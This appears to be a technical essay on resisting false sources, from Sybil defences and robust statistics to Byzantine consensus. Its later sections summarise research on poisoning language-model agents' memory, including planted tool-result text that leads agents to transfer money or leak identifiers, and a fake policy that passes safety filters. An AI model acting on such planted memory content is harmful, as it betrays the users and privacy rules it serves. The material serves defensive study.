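Wang and colleagues proposed a defence against large numbers of invented vehicles that uses physical meetings between phones instead of the positions phones report. Real phones come close to other people's phones as their owners drive, which a phone that exists only in software cannot do. Waze could record these meetings in a co-location graph, a network in which each account is a point and each verified meeting is a link.

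To verify that two phones were near each other, Waze's server would ask one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi. A nearby phone would pick up the code and send it to the server, but a distant computer could not receive the code. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

An attacker can still take a real phone out on the road, link invented phones to it, and link the invented phones to one another. But the invented phones connect to real users only through the attacker's real phone, and an algorithm called SybilRank looks for this pattern. It starts from a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known hotels, and calculates the probability that a short random walk along the links ends at each phone. It then divides that probability by the phone's number of links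 to give a trust score.

Suppose a hotel's Wi-Fi has met phones A and B, and phones A, B and C have all met one another. The attacker's phone has met C, and two invented phones have links only to the attacker's phone and to each other. A random walk of four steps from the hotel gives these results:

| Point | Links | Chance that the walk ends there | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Wi-Fi | 2 | 22.2% | 0.111 |
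| Phone A | 3 | 20.4% | 0.068 |
| Phone B | 3 | 20.4% | 0.068 |
| Phone C | 3 | 25.9% | 0.086 |
| Attacker's phone | 3 | 3.7% | 0.012 |
| Each invented phone | 2 | 3.7% | 0.019 |

The lowest score of an honest phone is more than three times that of an invented one. The walk has to be short, because a very long one would give every point in this network the same score.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 invented ones. They measured the chance that SybilRank ranks a randomly chosen invented user below a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one physical phone connecting the invented users to real ones, this chance was above 0.983, even after that phone had made 50,000 links. An attacker needed at least 500 physical phones that met real users to reduce it to 0.5.

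The method is less accurate for small groups. When one physical phone with 50,000 links supported only 20 invented phones, the result fell to 0.90. At that level, an average of about 1,000 out of 10,000 real users would rank below each invented phone. The Technion team needed only 15 simulated drivers for its jam, and on an empty road one was enough. The graph makes it hard to invent thousands of vehicles, but it could miss a small local attack. It would also do little against Weckert's cart, since his phones were real and could meet other phones in the street.

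The method would also flag some honest users. To count errors, the researchers flagged the 10% of accounts with the lowest scores. In a network of 11,000 accounts, that is 1,100, so even a perfect ranking would have flagged 100 real users along with the 1,000 fake accounts.

People with few links are most at risk, such as new users and anyone who refuses to let the app use Wi-Fi. Wang and colleagues suggest giving their data less weight until they have made some links, perhaps after a single trip. That should work in a city. But a driver in a remote area could make many trips without meeting another Waze user, and an honest report is most valuable there because nobody else is around to send one.

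The graph would also reduce drivers' privacy. The random codes do not identify a phone to its neighbours, but Waze's server would have to record which accounts had been close to each other, and the researchers suggest that a verification could last for months. Such a record could reveal who travels together or regularly visits the same place. The researchers decided not to collect real users' movements from Waze because of privacy concerns, which is partly why they tested the defence on simulated meetings. Real traffic may contain clusters of isolated drivers that the simulation lacks.

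### Estimating facts and reliability together

Another approach judges each source by how often it is right, regardless of who has met whom. The true state of a road is rarely available to check reports against, so truth discovery methods estimate the facts and the reliability of the sources at the same time. A typical method first takes a vote on each fact, giving every source equal weight. It then scores each source by how often it agreed with the results, votes again with more weight for higher-scoring sources, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

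Weighting reports by each source's past accuracy can work much better than a simple vote. Suppose one source, which has been right nine times for every error, reports that a road is open. Two others, each right only twice for every error, report that it is closed. If the sources err independently and the road was equally likely to be open or closed beforehand, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 2 × 2, or 9 to 4, that the road is open, whereas a simple vote would mark it closed.

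Sources that collude can make the same method produce false results. Suppose five sources report on ten roads. A, B and C are honest but sometimes wrong, and one person controls X and Y.

| Source | Roads 1 to 9 | Road 10, which is open |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 6 right, 3 wrong | Open |
| X and Y, each | 9 right | Closed |

The honest sources make their mistakes on different roads, so on each of the first nine roads four sources are right and one is wrong. The first vote gets all ten roads right, including road 10, where the honest sources win three to two.

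The method now scores the sources, starting each with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Each honest source has agreed with seven of the ten results, for a reliability of 8/12, or two right reports for every wrong one. X and Y have each agreed with nine, for a reliability of 10/12, or five to one. The second vote on road 10 is therefore

- open: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8
- closed: 5 × 5 = 25

The method now classifies the road as closed. This makes A, B and C look less reliable, because they disagree with the new result, while X and Y appear to have been right every time. The third vote raises the odds that the road is closed to about 44 to 1, or 98%, without any new evidence. The road is actually open, as the simple vote indicated, so the more sophisticated method has done worse.

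The error comes from treating X and Y as independent. If the software had counted them as one source, since one person controlled both, the second vote would have been 8 to 5 in favour of open. A single outside check, such as a traffic camera on road 10, would also have broken the circular dependence between the sources' scores and the answers.

Software can look for copying by checking which sources make the same mistakes, since independent sources seldom share many unusual mistakes. But X and Y had made no mistakes before road 10, and honest sources that are usually right would also agree on the first nine roads.

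## How many false sources can be outvoted?

A simple vote would have got road 10 right, because three honest sources outnumbered two false ones. An honest majority is enough when one trusted program collects every report and all the sources observe the same thing. A larger honest majority may be needed when agents have to agree among themselves or hear from only a few neighbours. If the honest sources share an error, even a large majority may be wrong.

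### Seven distance readings

Suppose seven sensors measure the distance to a stopped lorry and report 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52 and 200 metres. Six are roughly right and one is false. The mean is about 71.4 metres, which could lead a car to brake too late. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 50. If the false reading were 2,000 instead of 200, the mean would rise to about 329 and the median would still be 50.

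Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of readings that someone must falsify to move an estimate as far as they like. *Breakdown and groups* credits Donoho and Huber with introducing the version for finite samples in the early 1980s. With seven readings, the breakdown point is one in seven for the mean, the worst possible value, and four in seven for the median. For the median of n readings, it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* explains that this is the highest possible value for any estimate that shifts by ten metres when every reading does. This condition excludes useless rules such as always answering "50", which would never break down. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, instead uses the largest share of false readings an estimate can withstand, which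 is zero for the mean and three in seven for the median.

The next table shows what happens as the false readings approach half of the total. At each step, a false reading of 200 replaces the lowest honest one, which is the worst case for the median.

| False readings | All readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 200 | 71.4 | 50 |
| 2 | 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 200, 200 | 93.1 | 51 |
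| 3 | 50, 50, 51, 52, 200, 200, 200 | 114.7 | 52 |
| 4 | 50, 51, 52, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 136.1 | 200 |

As the number of false high readings grows, the median rises to the largest honest reading and then jumps to the false one. While false readings are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest readings, so the possible damage depends on how much the honest sensors disagree. If the honest readings ran from 30 to 70 metres, three false sensors could move the median to 70 without causing what statisticians call breakdown.

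A position on a map is harder to protect than a distance because it has two coordinates. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that there is no natural median in two or more dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a place that no source reported. Other methods withstand almost half of the reports being false, but they are more complicated.

### One collector, or agents that must agree

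Suppose at most f sources are false. A trusted collector, such as a map server that receives every report, needs f + 1 honest sources to outvote them, or 2f + 1 sources in total. With only 2f, the sources could split into two equal groups, and the collector could not tell from the reports alone which group was honest.

If agents have no trusted collector, a false agent can also tell different agents different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), using a story about generals who communicate by messenger. The same argument applies to three lorries in a convoy, where the leader tells two followers either to brake or to keep going. Honest followers must take the same action, and they must obey the leader if the leader is honest.

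Suppose the leader is honest and orders both followers to brake, but follower 2 is false and tells follower 1 that the order was to keep going. Follower 1 must still brake. Now suppose the leader is false. It orders follower 1 to brake and follower 2 to keep going, and follower 2 truthfully passes on what it heard. Follower 1 receives the same messages as before, so it brakes again. By the same reasoning, follower 2 must obey the order it received and keep going. The two honest lorries now do different things, and no rule can prevent this.

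A fourth lorry solves the problem. Each of the three followers passes the leader's order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If the leader is false and sends "brake", "brake" and "go", all three followers end up with the same three versions and brake. If one follower is false, each of the others still has two true copies of the order.

A group of agents that don't sign their messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f false ones. Lamport and colleagues prove this by showing that any solution for a smaller group would also solve the unsolvable three-member case, with each of the three simulating about a third of the group. Agents that only have to agree approximately, for example by acting within ten minutes of each other, need the same number.

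The algorithm also needs many messages. A count of its steps gives 9 messages for a single order among four agents, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten. These are the smallest groups that can withstand one, two and three false members, respectively. The algorithm also assumes that every message arrives, which vehicle radio does not guarantee.

Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement. If the leader signs two contradictory orders, the followers can show them to each other and see that the leader is false. They then apply the same rule to the same set of orders, so they agree no matter how many members are false. But if the leader's radar is faulty, the whole convoy will agree on a wrong distance. To get the distance right, the convoy needs several radars, most of them accurate, so the 2f + 1 requirement still applies.

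A shared map also prevents a contributor from telling each reader something different, provided the server shows everyone the same entry. In this respect, crowdsourced maps have an easier problem than vehicles that message one another directly.

### Sensors that report a range

Many sensors have a known accuracy, so a reading of 50 metres may mean "between 48 and 52". Marzullo (1990) combines such ranges in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The combined range therefore runs from the smallest value that meets this condition to the largest.

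Suppose four sensors report these distances to the lorry, and at most one is wrong:

- A: 46–51 metres
- B: 49–54 metres
- C: 50–53 metres
- D: 60–64 metres

Only the values from 50 to 51 lie in at least three of the four ranges, so the combined range is 50–51, which is narrower than any of the inputs. D must be wrong because its range does not overlap the combined range.

A false sensor can do more harm by reporting a very wide range that overlaps all the others. If D reported 0–200, the combined range would be 49–53. If C were also missing, it would be 46–54, which is wider than either honest sensor's range. Marzullo proves that with more than 3f sensors, the result is never wider than the widest correct range. If the software can reject implausibly wide ranges, 2f + 1 sensors are enough to keep the result's width within that limit. The reason for requiring 3f + 1 sensors differs from the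 one in the convoy, since no sensor here sends conflicting messages.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that Marzullo's combined range always contains the true value. Rushby generally prefers a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, because Marzullo's result can jump after a tiny change in a reading. Suppose three sensors, one of which may be wrong, report 48–50, 49–51 and 51–53. The combined range is 49–51. If the third range moves up slightly, it no longer touches the second, and the combined range shrinks to 49–50.

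### Agents that hear only their neighbours

In a large fleet, each agent may hear from only a few others. The agents can still agree on a number by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbours' values, but a single agent that never changes its value can then pull all the others to that value. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studied a simple protection. In each round, an agent discards the F largest values above its own and the F smallest values below its own, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

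For example, an agent with the value 50 hears 48, 49, 51, 52 and 200, and allows for one false neighbour. It discards 200 and 48, then averages 49, 50, 51 and 52 to get 50.5.

If no honest agent has more than F false neighbours, the honest agents' values stay within the range in which they started. Whether they reach agreement depends on the network. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight honest agents in two groups of four, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. Suppose one group starts at 50, the other starts at 60, and every agent allows for two false neighbours. Each agent then discards the only two values it receives from the other group, so neither group ever changes its value. The precaution prevents agreement even though no agent is false and splitting the network would require removing five agents.

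The researchers therefore define a stricter property, r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. A (2F + 1)-robust network always reaches agreement when each honest agent has at most F false neighbours that send everyone the same value. Some networks that are only 2F-robust fail. No network of n agents can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust (n/2 rounded up), so this guarantee requires at least 4F + 1 agents, or five for one false neighbour and nine for two.

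*Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the stricter condition as a trade-off for a method that is practical to compute. An agent needs to know nothing about the network beyond its own neighbours. However, LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check how robust an existing network is. Building a robust network is easier. A designer can start with a small robust group and link each new agent to at least r existing members. In a moving fleet, where links come and go, agreement is still certain if the network is robust enough at least once in every fixed number of rounds.

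A false agent can still influence the result by using a value within the honest agents' range. In a simulation with 14 agents, the 13 honest ones started with values between 0 and 1. The false agent could not push them outside that range, but it could have drawn them to any value within it by choosing that value and never changing it.

### Trimming among language-model agents

These guarantees apply to agents that follow a fixed rule, and language-model agents may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Every agent was honest and had no reason to prefer one number over another. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on a number that one of them had originally proposed. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Mentioning in the instructions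 that false agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added false agents, most failed runs never reached a decision, and agreement on a bad number was rare.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether trimming extreme numbers helps. They used 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. In theory, that many can withstand up to seven false agents. Before each agent saw the others' numbers, a software filter removed as many of the highest and lowest as there were false agents. With two false agents, groups without the filter agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings, while groups with it always agreed. Each percentage comes from only ten runs. The test also favoured the filter, because the researchers told the false agents to push towards the ends of the range and did not tell them about the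 trimming. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that false agents could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

Trimming works on numbers because software can sort them, but agents more often exchange sentences. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to written answers. Each agent evaluates its confidence in the answers it receives, filters them and refines its own answer over several rounds, so the protection depends on the agent's judgement instead of arithmetic.

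### Errors that fit the equations

Sources that measure different things can also check one another if equations link their measurements. Suppose one detector counts 100 cars approaching a junction, and detectors on the only two exits count 60 and 40. If the first exit's detector falsely reports 80, the exits add up to 120 and the software can detect an error. But if the approach detector also falsely reports 120, the totals match and the software can't detect the error from these counts.

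Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general form of this result. Grid operators estimate the state of the network, x, from meter readings z, using the linear model

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes how the readings depend on the state and e is ordinary measurement error. The software calculates the best estimate x̂ and then the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. A large residual triggers an alarm. If the false readings add Hc to the true ones, for any vector c, the estimate moves to x̂ + c and the residual becomes

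(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is unchanged, so the test cannot detect the error, however large c is. In the junction example, c is 20 extra cars leaving by the first exit.

A minority of false meters can be enough. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, ten were enough in most cases to set one chosen quantity to a false value, because few meters depend on any one quantity. But the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and must alter the readings before the software uses them. The study also used a simplified linear model of the grid.

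### How many sensors can correct an error

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when software can recover the true state despite false sensors. Their model describes a system whose state changes from x to Ax at each step, while its sensors read Cx. Up to q sensors, the same ones throughout, may report anything. Recovery after T steps is possible if and only if, for every nonzero z,

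|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q.

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, T − 1 is the power of A in the last term, and the left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between those states at some point. If there were only 2q such sensors, the readings from q of them might match one state and the readings from the other q might match the other, and the software could not determine which q were false. This is the same majority rule as before, applied only to the sensors whose readings can distinguish the two states.

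At the junction, 20 extra cars leaving by the first exit would change only two readings. Correcting one false detector requires a change in at least three, so the software can detect an error but can't identify which detector is wrong. Adding a second detector on the approach road and a second on one exit would solve this, because any change in the traffic would then affect at least three of the five readings.

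Repeated readings can also help. One reading from each of three position sensors gives no evidence of a car's speed, but a second reading from each does, and the software can then correct for one false sensor.

False sensors can be corrected only if they make up less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the maximum, which for seven sensors is three false ones. However, "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary coefficients, and in a real system each sensor may observe only a few quantities. In the simulated power grid, ten false meters could imitate a real change. By the condition above, no method could be certain of correcting five false meters there from a single set of readings, even if the other 1,117 were accurate.

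Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is also impractical for large systems, because it is NP-hard in general. The researchers propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of false sensors, but it may correct for fewer false sensors. The recovery condition ignores ordinary measurement noise.

### Who counts as a source?

All these results require a limit on the number of false sources, and the software usually has to guess that limit. For example, if the readings are 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 200 and 200, software that allows for one false source removes one reading from each end, and the mean of the rest is 80.6. If it allows for two, it removes two from each end, and the mean is 51.

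A high guess is safer in this example. It also worked for Anand and Pappas, whose filter was set for six false agents and still produced agreement when there were four, two or none. But their agents all heard one another. In LeBlanc and colleagues' network of two groups, allowing for two false neighbours when there were none prevented agreement. With Marzullo's method, a higher guess widens the resulting interval.

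Each source counted must also be a separate party. Someone who controls four Sybil identities among seven apparent sources can set the median to any value, and no one can detect this from the calculation alone. Counting a copied report as a separate source causes the same kind of error, even when no one intends to deceive.

The size of the fleet also doesn't matter if few of its members saw the place in question. If three cars have passed a pothole, there are three witnesses, enough to outvote one false report, whether the fleet has ten cars or 20,000. On the corridor that Zhao and colleagues described, about 6% of vehicles were connected, so about 50 vehicles would have to be within view of a spot for it to have three connected witnesses on average.

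### Ten witnesses worth two

Honest, separate witnesses can still make the same mistake. Suppose n sensors are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two sensors' errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. A standard result in statistics is that the average of their readings is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sensors. This is the effective number of sources.

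| Correlation ρ | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten sensors are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. The formula for this effective number describes the averaging of random errors, so its result can't be used in the 2f + 1 rule, which applies to deliberate falsehoods.

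Shared errors affect votes in a similar way. Suppose five cars each have a 10% chance of mistaking a patch of wet tar for a pothole. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. Now suppose half of each car's risk comes from a weakness in their common software, so that all five cars misidentify the same 5% of patches. Each car is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time, six times as often. Adding cars with the same software could not bring this below 5%, because every car in the fleet would be a false source on those patches.

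Elmenreich (2008) notes that infrared distance sensors can all go wrong in the same way in bright ambient light. He recommends combining different types of sensor whose errors are independent. But he also explains that engineers like to use identical sensors because they are easier to compare, diagnose and maintain. A fleet operator has similar reasons to run one version of the software in every car.

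## How does false content enter and stay in the memory of language-model agents?

Language-model agents that read the same memory can all make the same mistake, even if they run different models. False content usually gets into such a memory because an agent writes it there. The agent reads something untrue in an email, a web page or another agent's note, and its memory system saves it in a summary of the day's work. The content stays because later sessions retrieve it as background knowledge, and some of them write it down again.

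### Retrieve, act, write

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two formulas. They divide an agent's work into sessions, each devoted to one task. Before session t, software searches the memory for entries that seem relevant to the user's request, xₜ:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, ρ is the search, and cₜ is the text it returns, which the software adds to the request. The agent then does its task, for example by reading emails or booking a hotel. The record of the session, τₜ, contains the request, every action, every result and the final response. At the end of the session, the memory system uses this record to update the memory:

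Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The write operation U differs between systems. It may extract single facts, link new notes to old ones, or rewrite existing entries.

Suppose a city's agent has an empty memory, M₀, and its first task is to plan Saturday's bus routes. It finds a forum post online claiming that Canal Bridge is closed to buses, and the write operation saves the claim in M₁. The next day, the agent has to plan a school trip. Its memory search returns the entry about the bridge, the agent chooses a detour, and the write operation adds "School trip goes by Station Road because Canal Bridge is closed." M₂ now contains two entries that agree, but both depend on the same forum post.

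Neither formula requires a check on whether an entry is true, though a designer can build one into U or ρ.

### How an observation becomes a fact

A session record contains text from outsiders, such as a forum post, next to the user's own words. An agent has to shorten the record when saving it to memory, and can easily drop phrases like "according to a forum post". Without them, the claim appears more certain than it did in the source, and the entry no longer shows where it came from. True content loses its source in the same way, so an agent that reads the entry later can't treat a missing source as a warning sign.

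In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely claims that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as a user preference. The claim then has more authority than it had in the email, and the agent may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

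*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies four channels through which content can reach an agent's memory and nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit. This creates a difficulty for designers because frequent writing and retrieval also make a memory useful.

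False content can enter and stay in an agent's memory without an attacker. In the experiments of *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the agent itself wrote every false record after the starting point, in good faith, from what it had read. The store could become 99% false. Runs ended with the store either nearly all false or nearly all true, and the first few steps determined which. Software that looks for planted content would have found nothing in these runs.

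Entries can also go out of date. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a fleet in which one agent updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one.

### One planted text, many later tasks

Yang and colleagues built the MemoryDojo benchmark to measure how long a single piece of planted text affects an agent. It contains 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that an agent completes in order. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories the agent stays in one domain. In 31 it moves between all four, and in another 31 it does the same after its memory has taken in about 48 earlier conversations.

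The researchers put the text into the result of one tool, usually in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The text was meant to make the agent do something specific, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems.

The table shows the single-domain results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna, using text that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system.

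| Memory system | Runs in which memory stored the text | Later tasks in which the search returned it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

One planted text affected later tasks in every system tested. The worst case was A-MEM, where it affected 21.02% of all later tasks and at least one later task in 45.70% of runs.

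Four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, so most of the differences between systems arose after storage. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions, which tend to keep the original wording. Graphiti also saves whole sessions, but its search returns short facts drawn from them. In one banking run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but the search results left it out. Mem0 stored the text less often than the other four, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

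The agent usually did not act on the text it retrieved. With four of the systems, it acted on the text in about a quarter of the tasks where the search returned it, and with Mem0 in about a seventh. The model also affects this rate. When the researchers used tuned text and a different model, GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti returned the text in 38% of later tasks and the agent acted on it in 0.3%.

Memory also allowed the text to affect the agent in later sessions. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the text immediately in 25% of runs and at least once later in 46%. So in at least a fifth of runs, the agent did not act on the text when it first read it but did in a later session. A test that stopped after the first session would have counted those runs as safe.

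Tuning the text to each memory system raised the highest figures for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71% of runs and 46% of later tasks. The untuned results therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

MemoryDojo follows one agent from session to session, so applying its results to fleets is an inference. The two formulas would look the same if each session belonged to a different agent using the same memory. But the agents in a fleet may have different models, tasks and permissions, and may write at the same time. The trajectories that move between domains are the closest substitute for a fleet with several jobs. In these trajectories, text aimed at one domain also affected tasks in other domains with four of the five systems, though less often. The search returned the text less often in those tasks, and when it did, the agent was much less likely to act on it.

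The planted texts were also instructions, whereas a false road closure is a claim about the world. An agent may have reason to suspect a stored order to send money, but it has less reason to doubt a stored report that a road is closed.

### Persistence and propagation

Planted content can reach a later session by two routes, which Yang and colleagues measured separately. Persistence means that the search returns an entry written in the session where the agent first read the planted text. Propagation means that the search returns an entry that took on the content later, because the agent wrote a new entry or the memory system rewrote an old one. In the Canal Bridge example, the entry from the bus-planning session shows persistence, and the entry about the school trip shows propagation.

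Across the five systems, 60–82% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved only original entries. The other 18–40% retrieved at least one later entry derived from them. This group includes the 13–32% of sessions that retrieved both kinds and the 1–8% that retrieved only later entries.

These figures may be low for some real systems. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved entries out of the session record so that the memory does not copy itself at every step. Content can therefore spread only if it appears in what the agent does or says, or if the memory system rewrites or links entries on its own. A product that saved the agent's whole input would probably create more copies.

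Yang and colleagues suggest that descendants can make a false entry more convincing, because an instruction that appears in several entries may look like an established requirement. This is the same double counting as in the Mill Road example, except that a single agent can produce all the entries that look like independent sources. Tuned text spread more and agents obeyed it more, which fits the suggestion but does not prove it, since the tuning also changed the wording.

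Content can also return indirectly. Memora links short facts to the longer records they came from. In one run, the search found a harmless fact, followed its link and brought back the record that contained the planted text. Someone checking only the list of facts would not have found the planted text.

In the trajectories that moved between domains, which ran for up to 60 sessions, the agent acted on the text less often in later sessions with every system except Letta. Letta supplies a small core memory in every session regardless of the task, so the agent can read content stored there without a search having to retrieve it.

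### Competition from true entries

Earlier research had suggested that an ordinary user could easily poison a shared memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack called MINJA. The attacker has no access to the memory and can only send the agent requests, like any other user. These requests lead the agent to write false records itself. When another user later asks about one patient, for instance, the agent may retrieve those records and answer with another patient's data. The attack works because the agent keeps one memory for all its users, a design that Dong and colleagues describe as common.

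The tests covered three kinds of agent, which handled medical records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false record, and the rate was above 95% in every setting. The false records then changed the answers to an average of 76.8% of the victims' requests, with a range of 57% to 99%.

The memories in these tests started almost empty, with four records for the medical agent and none for the others, although ordinary users' requests arrived along with the attacker's. In a further test, Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and the shopping site.

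Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested the attack on a medical agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B, close to the original result for similar data. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

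The two models resisted the attack at different points. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful injections fell from 100% to 27%. The Llama agent still accepted nearly all the false records, but it followed the correct examples when it answered. The false records remained in memory, though. When the researchers let the search return ten entries instead of three and doubled the attack requests from two to four, the attack's success rate rose to 27% on Llama and 38% on GPT-4o-mini. Doubling the requests alone had made little difference, so the wider search was probably responsible.

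This small study used one pair of patients, one question and two small models that were already old when it was published. It searched the memory by similarity of spelling, while Dong and colleagues mostly compared meanings. The paper predicts that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to poison. That is plausible for patients with many records, but the total number of records may matter less than the number that resemble the request.

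Suppose a store has a thousand entries and a search returns the three most relevant to a question about Canal Bridge. A single false entry about the bridge may not make the top three if twenty true entries also concern it. But if the false entry is the only one about the bridge, the search will probably return it, however many entries there are about other roads.

MemoryDojo supports the general point with newer models. Every system returned the planted text less often when the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations than in the same tasks without them. With those conversations in memory, Letta returned the text in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it. The agent acted on the text most often with Memora, but still in only 5.3% of later tasks. Because the runs were long, however, the text affected at least one later task in 45% of Memora's runs.

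### Readers that never saw the source

A false entry in a shared memory reaches agents that never read the email or web page it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, cites experiments in which harmful content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones. It concludes that safety checks on each agent are not enough when the memory can carry corrupted content between them.

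The most direct test of a fleet's memory is *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026). In it, six agents read sources and wrote to one store over six rounds. Another agent, which had seen none of the sources, then answered a question using only the store. The researchers repeated this with four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5) and invented all the facts so that no model could already know the answers.

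When the store held one false entry on the subject and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim as fact in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5, by far the most capable of the four, did barely better than the others. The reader had no other source to consult. It declined to answer whenever the store had admitted no entry, but it could not tell a false entry from a true one by reading it.

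A true entry beside the false one made errors much less common. The reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 such cases, and both answers in another 29%. The models differed here, with the false claim appearing in 60% of Qwen's answers and 16% of Claude's. The protection weakened as false entries accumulated, and with three or more beside a single true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of cases. All these mixed cases came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source confirmed the truth two rounds later, so the benefit may be smaller without that confirmation.

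Li and colleagues also tested how much harm agents cause by rereading the store and writing its contents back. They let the agents write freely but switched off their access to existing entries. With Claude Opus 5, the agents then proposed 2.2 entries per run instead of 8.3, so they had been writing most entries after reading the store. The number of false entries over 60 runs hardly changed, at 27 compared with 28, and nearly all the falsehoods had come from the original sources.

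This seems to conflict with *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, where an agent filled a store with its own errors. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical. Six rounds may be too few for errors to build up. Li and colleagues' agents also kept receiving material from outside, while an agent that works mainly from its own notes has less to correct it.

### When the model gets the blame

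If a false entry causes an agent to do something wrong, the people responsible for the agent may blame the model and retrain or replace it, leaving the entry in memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (May 2026) studied this problem with three agents that share a memory store. One collects data, one analyses it and one writes a company report.

The researchers added a document that looked like an official company policy to a store with 90 genuine ones. It led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules told them to leave out. They describe four stages, which they call the Trust Laundering Chain:

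1. Someone uploads the document through the normal route, and safety filters accept it.
2. The store saves it without recording where it came from, so it has the same standing as every genuine policy.
3. The agents' searches return it in later sessions.
4. The agents comply, and the software writes their output back to the store.

With the 14 strongest documents, the share of outputs that obeyed the privacy rule fell to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions and was still at that level after 20.

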